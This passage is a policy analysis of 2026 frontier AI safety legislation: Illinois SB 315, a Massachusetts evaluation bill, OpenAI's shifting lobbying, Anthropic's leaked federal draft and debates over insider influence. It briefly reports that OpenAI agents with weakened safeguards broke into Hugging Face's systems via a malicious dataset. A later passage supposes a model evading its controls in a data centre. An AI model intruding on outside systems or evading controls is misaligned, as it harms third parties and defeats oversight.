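OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. SB 315 required independent audits, and according to Transformer, this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed such a requirement in a state bill. Anthropic's position had also shifted a little, since it had previously endorsed SB 53, which did not require audits.

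SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (Broadband Breakfast, *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). SB 3444's legislative record lists three extensions of its committee deadline but no committee vote, and on 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

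### What SB 315 requires

The enacted law, the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to comply with its main duties.

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
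| Safety framework | A condition of immunity | A duty from 2028 |
| Outside checks | None required | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Liability for a catastrophe | None, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Unchanged |
| Penalty for breaking the framework | Loss of immunity | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| If federal rules overlap | The act lapses | Developers may follow equivalent federal rules, provided these also require audits |

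An auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law requires auditors only to check that the developer has complied, although a news article reposted by SoylentNews described the audits as safety testing of the models. If a company's framework promises one easy test of whether a model can help make pathogens, the company can pass the audit by running that test and reporting it honestly, even if a harder test would have shown the model to be dangerous.

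Internal governance staff gain more from Illinois's SB 315 than from California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that both laws require an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns, and that Illinois also lets staff use a state hotline. Each year, an outside auditor must assess whether the developer has appointed senior staff to carry out its controls and empowered them to do so. The auditor might therefore support an employee whose warnings management has ignored.

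The final text contains none of the child-safety duties that Anthropic had supported in SB 3261. It is unclear who removed them. Fernandez told NBC News that the law matched testing that leading developers already did voluntarily, and would set a "baseline" for all of them. So, as with SB 53, Anthropic was supporting a law that would require it to change little.

The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, as it had opposed SB 53. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said the bill would "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors". The worry is reasonable, since few people yet have experience auditing a frontier developer. OpenAI is one of the group's partners, so it may have been helping to fund opposition to a bill it had endorsed.

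### "Reverse federalism"

About a week after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Lehane described the company's strategy to Politico as "reverse federalism". OpenAI would encourage large states to pass nearly identical laws rather than wait for Congress to set a national standard. Together these laws would work as a national standard, which Congress could adopt later. Lehane took the idea from data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured similar laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates thought most of those laws heavily favored the industry, particularly because people could not sue under them.

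Lehane said that states as inclined to regulate as California were always going to have rules, and that the only question was "what kind". Supporting a state law was therefore also a way to limit what the state would demand. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that OpenAI's shifting preferences between state and federal rules were consistent with its constant interest in "who holds the pen".

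OpenAI's endorsement of audits is the best evidence that it had come to accept stronger rules. A wish for uniform state laws does not explain the endorsement, since a company that wanted only uniformity would have asked Illinois to copy California and leave out the audits. Calvin told Politico that he would have predicted that request and was pleasantly surprised to be wrong.

In a policy agenda published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) went further and asked Congress to require CAISI, the federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models. In March 2025 Lehane had wanted such testing to be voluntary. OpenAI still wanted federal law to preempt state laws on the same risks, but now only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. OpenAI did not say in the agenda what should happen to a model that did badly in an evaluation.

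### The Massachusetts bill

A Massachusetts bill soon tested how much regulation OpenAI would accept. On 23 July, the state's Senate passed a large economic development bill that included AI safety rules, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). The rules would require large developers to have independent evaluators assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described them as potentially the strictest state safeguards in the country.

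An evaluator examines the model itself, so it could catch a dangerous model that passes an Illinois audit. However, an evaluator needs much closer access to the developer's systems than an auditor does, and needs it several times a year.

Anthropic supported the Massachusetts AI safety bill, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarises a report in The Information. Fernandez wrote that the bill "raises the bar on AI safety" without stopping innovation. In August, OpenAI's policy executives wrote to legislators asking for a yearly audit like Illinois's and warning against "fragmented oversight".

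OpenAI's preference for federal evaluations had some merit. An evaluator with deep access could leak valuable secrets, and a federal agency is better placed to vet evaluators and handle classified information. But Congress had not created such a system, and OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 as a way to make progress in the meantime. When Massachusetts proposed stronger requirements, OpenAI used the Illinois law to argue for weaker ones.

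The House version contains no AI safety rules, and negotiators from both chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. The bill dies if they do not agree on one and pass it by 5 January 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

### The September post and the claim about SB 53

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wanted Congress to pass it before the end of its session and apply it only to the few developers of the most capable systems. He also proposed that governments agree on when development should slow or stop.

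Lehane endorsed four California bills that were awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. One would set up a process for approving organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. The other two concerned children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

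Lehane was less candid about older laws. He wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, SB 315 and "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. The claim about Massachusetts is accurate only in a narrow sense, because OpenAI favoured yearly audits there as a substitute for the evaluations in the bill, which it opposed.

The claim about SB 53 is misleading. OpenAI was not among the bill's registered supporters in 2025, and Lehane's August letter asked California to accept compliance with other regimes instead. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken the bill. Lehane's own remarks partly support Calvin's account. He told Politico that OpenAI's lobbyists had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions.

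OpenAI supported SB 53 in 2026, when the law was already in force and had become the model for other states. By April, a spokesperson was telling Munis that the company had worked with legislators in both states to pass their laws. A company can shape a bill and then sincerely support the result, but Lehane's sentence suggests that OpenAI was an ally while the outcome was still in doubt.

### Before and after the Hugging Face incident

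On 21 July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had caused the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation, and one of the models was a more capable, unreleased system. The agents used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

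By then OpenAI had disowned the safe harbor, endorsed SB 315 with its audits, adopted reverse federalism and asked Congress for mandatory federal evaluations, so the incident can't explain any of these changes. Pritzker had signed SB 315 two weeks before the admission.

The incident's effect is easier to see in September, when Lehane proposed that developers give prompt written notice if a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security and accesses its protected systems. He did not mention Hugging Face, but the description fits what had happened there. OpenAI had also been asking California to require such notice, and Stan noted that the company wanted to toughen a state law it had once fought.

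Political pressure had grown too. Two days after the admission, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Still, the incident did not make OpenAI accept every stricter rule, because in August it wrote letters opposing the Massachusetts evaluations.

### What moved OpenAI in May

SB 3444's poor prospects are enough to explain why OpenAI abandoned the safe harbor. By mid-May the bill had gone three months without a committee vote, and supporting it had brought the company only criticism. But those prospects do not explain why OpenAI endorsed audits, since it could have dropped SB 3444 and stayed neutral on SB 315.

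Deadlock in Congress explains the interest in state laws. Attempts to preempt state laws had failed twice in 2025, and Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said he would not have sponsored it if the federal government had acted. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* made the same connection two days after the bill passed. But Congress was just as deadlocked in April, when OpenAI was backing SB 3444, so something else must explain why OpenAI changed its position when it did.

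Public opinion fits the timing better. In May two new polls found overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing, and Lehane told Politico that relatively strong rules could help reverse the public's growing opposition to AI. The release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had also alarmed Washington. More than 30 members of Congress had signed a letter about AI and cybersecurity, and the White House was considering some form of vetting for new models. OpenAI may have concluded that stricter rules were coming anyway. The approaching midterm elections in November added to this pressure. PYMNTS noted that legislators increasingly saw fighting the AI industry as a way to win votes. The election results came too late to affect OpenAI's decisions.

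Google faced the same polls, Congress and elections, but there is no record of it endorsing SB 315, and it belongs to a trade association that fought the bill. So something specific to OpenAI probably mattered too. One possible factor is pressure from its staff. Transformer reported that employees expressed disappointment about SB 3444 before the company dropped it. They also raised the company's policy decisions with Lehane's team around the time of the tense May meeting about the super PAC, though it is unclear whether that meeting came before Niedermeyer's second testimony. Another possible factor is embarrassment at having promoted such an unpopular bill, which would also have strengthened the employees' complaints.

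The evidence for staff pressure is weaker here than for Greg Brockman's donations. Brockman told employees in writing that their distress had affected his decision, whereas OpenAI described its change on the Illinois bills only as part of an "iterative process". No named employee has taken credit for the change. Staff complaints probably made SB 3444 harder for Lehane to defend, but there is no evidence that employees asked for SB 315 or its audits.

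One person's contribution to the September position is on record, that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Lehane gave three reasons for acting quickly: the abilities of OpenAI's new Astra model, early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay in which Pachocki called for "extreme caution". Pachocki is both a researcher and one of OpenAI's most senior leaders, so he could make his views heard without a petition.

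## Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had been showing to a few congressional offices. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules five weeks earlier, but Anthropic's staff had gone further by drafting legislation. Safety advocates who often sided with Anthropic called the draft weaker than a bill already before Congress, and within days the company promised to rewrite part of its draft. A comparison with Anthropic's earlier proposals shows which powers its staff gave the government in the draft and which they left out.

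### The framework behind the draft

Anthropic based the draft on its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, in which it had also set its condition for preemption. It proposed to regulate developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

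Developers would publish their results, along with a report on their overall risks every six months. They would also have to bring in an outside evaluator and give it access to their most capable models and unredacted reports. The evaluator could publicly disagree with the company's conclusions. Anthropic warned that developers might shop around for the most generous evaluator, and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

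Anthropic's announcement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a legal power to block dangerous models that went "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". The framework left the design of this power open. An agency might prohibit a developer from releasing further models if an evaluation was missing or inadequate, or if it found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to ask a court for such an order instead of issuing it directly. Congress could also let emergency restrictions take effect at once and lapse if a court did not uphold them. Licensing evaluators was optional too. Whoever turned the framework into a bill therefore had to choose between stronger and weaker versions.

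### The draft beside the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill on the same subject, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), they had split their June draft into 11 bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk in a separate one. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The largest developers would also need an independent evaluator to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

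Anthropic's draft would set up a similar system, with safety frameworks, outside evaluators and incident reports to the Commerce Department. The draft's terms in the table come from Business Today, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
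|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence, which requires independence from the industry and adequate methods |
| Who can halt a model | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | The commerce secretary |
| Proof required | Commerce must prove an imminent risk to a judge, who does not defer to it and must consider the harm an order would do | A written finding of imminent risk, or a preliminary one for a temporary order |
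| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered |
| Other federal agencies | May not halt a model | May not halt a model on these grounds, and nor may the president |
| State laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
| State orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Blocked | No specific clause, and general state laws survive |
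| Power to update the rules | Almost none | Commerce reviews the rules on frameworks every year |

Who can halt a model matters most in an emergency. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model inside a developer's data centre is evading its controls and could soon attack a power grid. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could order the developer to stop using it that day, without a hearing if there was no time for one. The order could last up to 45 days, and a court could normally review it only after the secretary had made it final. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to prepare a case and persuade a judge, and the model could keep running until the judge ruled. The FRONTIER Act would be much faster, but it would let one political appointee shut down a company's main product for weeks before a court examined the reasons.

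The two bills agree on more than critics suggest. They use the same threshold of harm, override state laws on the same three subjects and stop other federal agencies from acting alone to halt models. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce update its rules, but Commerce could raise but not lower the computing and revenue thresholds, so changing them could only reduce the number of companies covered.

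Anthropic's draft was stronger in a few places. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, automated AI research and models that escape containment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked that it employed auditors continuously and gave them better access to information. But he thought the access clause needed more work and might violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The FRONTIER Act also gave evaluators unredacted records and access to staff and systems, so the two bills differed on access only in degree.

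The draft bill's power to halt a model's internal use improved on the June framework, whose remedies concerned deployed models. The FRONTIER Act already included this power.

### Critics and a partial defender

In the first reactions to the leak, collected by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft left him "viscerally angry". He objected that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent an imminent catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer but not the harm to the public from refusing one. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model themselves. Calvin concluded that getting a court to restrict a frontier model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

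State courts matter here. According to Mowshowitz, at about the time of the leak eight states were suing OpenAI and asking to halt its tests of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. A clause like Anthropic's might have blocked that request. Calvin's comparison with existing law is less certain for the federal government, because Anthropic said its draft left national security powers and export controls intact.

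Hashim mainly complained that the bill was too rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so once the bill had overridden state laws, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. He noted that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thought AI might be fully able to improve itself as soon as 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also objected to the bill's rigidity. In July she had praised the FRONTIER Act for its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases.

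Mowshowitz accused Anthropic's policy team of putting the company's commercial and political interests ahead of safety. He also objected to the timing, because he feared that Republicans would use their last months in control of Congress to trade important state laws for disclosure rules with little enforcement.

Bullock was more favourable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for writing one when other frontier developers had not. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on emergency powers and rulemaking, and thought new bills should go further now that political opinion had shifted. He later added that it was "kind of wild" that Anthropic did not require auditors to be licensed, because developers would choose whichever auditor was cheapest and least demanding, a risk Anthropic itself had warned of in June.

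Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, said the draft also failed Anthropic's own test for preemption, which was that the federal law be at least as strong as the framework. The draft overrode state laws but omitted the framework's licences, evaluator ratings and emergency restrictions. Bores was right, although the framework had presented those measures only as options.

Advocacy groups had also published their minimum terms before the leak, so Anthropic's staff could have predicted much of the reaction. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode and others asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of strong state laws.

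David Sacks had attacked from the opposite side in August, but his phrase "DMV for AI" does not describe the draft well, because the draft licensed neither models nor evaluators and required officials to go to court to stop a release.

### Anthony Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the criticism on X within three days. He said the draft put the framework into legislative language because federal policymakers had wanted to see what the ideas would look like as a bill. He then addressed four criticisms.

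| | Criticism | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | The draft gives up state safety laws, and state power to suspend models, for weak federal rules | Preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and Anthropic will revise the wording to protect more state powers |
| Blocking models | Commerce must prove too much before a judge will act | Courts should act fast in an emergency but apply a meaningful standard, because officials could abuse the power |
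| Threshold of harm | Fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage is too high | The figures come from California law and do not affect liability, but it is "probably time to re-evaluate" them |
| Changes since June | The draft ignores the summer's incidents | It covers internal use and requires reports when a model breaks out, and more proposals will follow |

Cimino made a real concession on preemption when he said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company called its original wording "not precise enough". That description is generous, because the clause listed three subjects on which states could not legislate. Cimino also said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted a very strong federal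 standard in return for preemption, but in 2025 Amodei had asked Congress only for a transparency standard.

Cimino conceded less on blocking models. He compared the court procedure to urgent action against workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those hazards are ordinary, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wanted officials to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

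Cimino was right that the threshold came from California. But SB 53 uses it to define the risks a developer's framework must cover, while his draft also used it to decide when a judge could stop a model. Mowshowitz objected that the Hugging Face break-in would not have reached the threshold, even though any reasonable person would want developers to report such an event. He was right that the break-in would not have let a judge stop the model, but probably wrong about reporting, since the draft required a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems. The June framework would have required a report of lost control only if someone died or was injured, so Anthropic's staff had strengthened the reporting requirement after the incident.

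None of the four points addressed Hashim's objection that Commerce could never tighten the rules. Cimino promised proposals on requirements for evaluators and on evaluator shopping, but improving the draft in those areas would not give regulators the power to improve the law after it passes.

### Why the draft was weaker

Cimino said the draft was a basis for discussion and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that didn't constrain state or federal regulation. His account explains the preemption clause fairly well. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the FRONTIER Act, which had sponsors from both parties, contained a similar clause.

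In July, senior senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were close to proposing their own AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, which relays a report by Punchbowl, says the company objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power. If the anonymous sources were right, two leading Republicans were willing to accept stronger enforcement than Anthropic was, so the need for votes does not explain the weak power to block models in Anthropic's own draft. The same sources said Anthropic also pushed for public disclosure of risks, so its staff were strengthening one part of the senators' bill while resisting another.

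Distrust of the Trump administration better explains the weak blocking power. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the White House used export controls in June to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its most advanced models. To avoid breaking the order, the company withdrew the models for everyone, and they were unavailable for nearly three weeks. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the order a "de facto licensing regime" and said it showed the need for a proper law.

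Bullock suggested that a developer that took safety seriously might still limit emergency powers and rulemaking if it feared that a hostile president would abuse them. The journalist Kelsey Piper was less sympathetic but reached a similar conclusion, writing that Anthropic seemed terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. The draft supports their explanation, since it was weakest where officials would have had discretion and stronger on security and auditors' access, which depend less on who is in office.

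However, Anthropic's government affairs staff distrusted regulators before Trump returned to office. In 2024 Hank Dempsey opposed letting California, a state run by Democrats, enforce rules before harm occurs. The events of 2026 may have strengthened this distrust, but they don't explain why the draft took powers away from state courts, which the Trump administration does not control. And if the draft left export controls intact, as Cimino said, it might not have prevented a repeat of the June order.

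Hashim emphasised commercial interest as the explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted in June that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A sudden order to withdraw its best model would cost it revenue and alarm investors. Unlicensed evaluators would probably be cheaper too. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said he thought many of the views on AI safety were genuine, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were also vulnerable to cheaper competitors.

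A company concerned only with its profits would probably have asked for more than Anthropic did in this draft. Cimino said the draft preserved state liability law, under which a catastrophe could cost a company far more than an audit. Anthropic did not request the kind of safe harbor that OpenAI had supported in Illinois, and the draft added duties on security and incident reports. Still, a halted model is both a political and a commercial problem for Anthropic, so the two motives cannot be fully separated. Together they explain the enforcement provisions better than negotiating tactics do.

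Anthropic's proposal became weaker between the June framework and the draft bill. The framework contained stronger and weaker ways to block a model, and the draft that Cimino's team circulated used a weaker one. It is not public whether his team or Amodei and other executives made that choice.

### Amodei's essays and the staff

Amodei had publicly asked for something more ambitious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, he argued that AI development should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the calls two days later and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

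The leaked draft contained no limit on the pace of development. Cimino said that some of Amodei's ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to put them into law. This is a fair excuse for omitting a limit on pace, which no legislature had tried, but not for omitting licences for evaluators, which Anthropic had suggested three months before the essay.

Mowshowitz hurried to publish his first post partly so that Anthropic's employees could look into the draft and ask questions. Some may have done so, but no named employee is known to have criticised the draft in public. Jacob Coxon resigned a month before the leak, so his resignation was not a response to the bill. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, had openly criticised the super PAC that the company's president funded. The known pressure on Anthropic to revise its draft came from outside the company, including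 advocates who had worked with it on SB 53.

No revised text had become public by early December. The closest thing was a second essay by Amodei, published on 30 November, which outlined possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and safety thresholds they would have to meet before going further. Independent evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside each company, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

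Amodei said that Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

These proposals went well beyond the October draft, but the reaction to the leak is only one of several possible explanations. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Once the new majorities take office in January, a bill will depend less on Republicans who insist on preemption, though Trump would still have to sign it. Amodei had also been arguing for a slower pace since September, so he may have planned to publish such an outline anyway.

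### The bills of November and December

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three bills stronger than Anthropic's draft. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Obernolte has not joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced their bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later released a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills.

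All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ in how much the government would decide for itself.

| | Who tests the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
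| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside each company | Safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and liability for models' unintended actions |

Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would let CAISI, the federal testing body, limit how quickly a developer's models became more capable and require human oversight of AI research. The commerce secretary's power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

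Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have taken public positions on any of the three bills by 4 December. The MONITOR Act was only a day old, so their silence on it means little. Their earlier proposals suggest where they might object.

Anthropic's position is closest to the SAFE AI Act, since Amodei's November essay also called for evaluators inside companies and limits on AI systems building their successors. But under the bill, the evaluators would work for the government, and the commerce secretary would have the emergency powers that Anthropic's October draft gave to a judge. If Anthropic's federal affairs staff asked Congress to give those powers to the courts instead, that would suggest the draft reflected a settled view and not just a bargaining position.

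Preemption of state laws may be the harder issue for OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company's June plan for federal regulation described preemption in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Altman and Greg Brockman have since called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", which could fit any of the bills.

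Google's and Meta's positions are harder to predict. Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September, but Google had opposed the Massachusetts evaluations a few weeks earlier. WLRN named nobody from Meta among the leaders who agreed with Amodei.

The developers may have to hire evaluators before Congress settles the rules for them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, has given the developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

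## Arguments and research on whether insiders can move a company

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, urged Anthropic's employees to say openly that the company's leaked draft bill was a bad proposal. He thought the policy team would probably "see reason" if employees kept up the pressure. Some people who worry about AI take policy jobs at the developers, hoping to change what these companies ask of governments. Others think such jobs mostly help the companies resist regulation.

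### The case for holding a policy post

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. An alignment researcher at a developer achieves little if nobody can solve the problem before someone builds a system too powerful to control. A colleague who works on policy might still help, because a government can limit what companies build without knowing how to make it safe. This argument has four premises:

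1. Binding rules reduce the risk even without a technical solution.
2. The person in the post changes the company's position or the text of a law.
3. The change survives commercial pressure.
4. The change does more good than the harm the same post does by helping the company lobby against rules.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes rules that would not depend on a technical solution. States would prohibit training above a set amount of computing, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let rival states check their compliance. The rules apply to training because it is easier to control than the use of models. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The limit would also have to fall over time because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability, by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year.

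None of the state laws that company staff have helped to shape does anything like this. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and Barnett notes that his monitoring may be of little direct use for such rules. Weak rules can even do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game in which one company builds a general-purpose model and others adapt it for particular uses. In this game, a weak safety standard that binds only the adapting companies can make the final product less safe, intuitively because the first company can do less if the law makes the others do more. Microsoft and Google lobbied the EU for something similar, with the heaviest duties falling on companies that apply AI.

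However, in the same game, suitable standards for both kinds of company improved safety and performance compared with no regulation, and the American state laws do bind the companies that build the models. A modest law might also make a strict one easier to introduce, since officials who already receive test results and incident reports would need less time to design a limit on training. That is plausible, but it works only if legislators later strengthen the law.

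It is hard to show that any one employee changes a company's position. Executives may hire people who already agree with them, and an employee's influence has to be compared with that of whoever would otherwise have had the job. A commenter on the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggested that people overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. The commenter suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone.

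Legal texts are the best evidence against this doubt. For example, the proposal on reasonable care in Hank Dempsey's letter reached the final version of SB 1047, which is good evidence that policy staff can change a bill. But another lobbyist with the same instructions might have obtained the same wording, and most of what Dempsey requested made the bill less demanding.

Changes to a law also tend to last longer than changes to a company's position. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than three years, and OpenAI went from proposing federal licences to offering voluntary testing in less than two. But a developer that regrets supporting SB 53 must obey it until legislators or the courts remove it. So an employee who wins an argument inside the company has reason to get the result into law quickly. The company may still lobby to undo that law. Anthropic's draft would have overridden parts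 of SB 53, which the company had endorsed 13 months earlier.

The last premise is the hardest to defend, because policy staff rarely get to work only on the clauses they like. Suppose an employee persuades her company to accept yearly audits, then drafts an amendment that bars the state from acting until harm has occurred. Legislators may trust the amendment more because they know she cares about safety. Whether she has reduced the risk depends on which clause matters more, and she is badly placed to judge that impartially.

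Her defenders can reply that someone else would have written the amendment, but by the same reasoning, someone else might also have obtained the audits. This argument justifies her job only if, compared with her likely replacement, she does more extra good than extra harm. That could be true of someone with rare technical knowledge or someone willing to refuse assignments, but it is less likely to be true of a lobbyist who presents positions that other people chose.

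### Does the need for profit decide the matter?

Some critics think commercial pressure prevents insiders from changing what a company does. Training frontier models costs so much that only large technology companies and investors can pay for it. These funders expect a return, and can take their money and chips elsewhere if a developer accepts limits that its competitors avoid. On this view, only companies that maximise profit stay at the frontier, whatever their founders believed.

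Policy staff then have to serve profit too. If a proposal would hurt the business, executives can veto it or cut the budget of the team that produced it. Employees learn not to make such proposals, partly to protect their pay and future influence, and this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The critics exempt technical safety research from this argument, because a more reliable model is also a better product. Binding rules are different because they are meant to make companies do what they would not choose to do.

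Altman's quick return to OpenAI in November 2023, after Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, fits this account. Anthropic is a better test because it has done the most to present itself as an exception. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Dario Amodei exchanged lists of the company's decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

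Calvin's list included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the abandoned promise to pause and the draft itself. Amodei responded by citing Anthropic's support for SB 53, its delay of the Mythos model, its clash with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and a gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

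Most of these items are weak evidence about lobbying. A company can give away stock and still oppose every bill, and Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53. Two other positions are better evidence against the profit argument. Anthropic backed the Massachusetts evaluations that OpenAI and Google opposed, and, while preparing to go public, it asked Congress to leave state liability law in place. Both positions could prove expensive, and Anthropic could have stayed silent on either. The draft's weak power to halt models is evidence for the profit argument.

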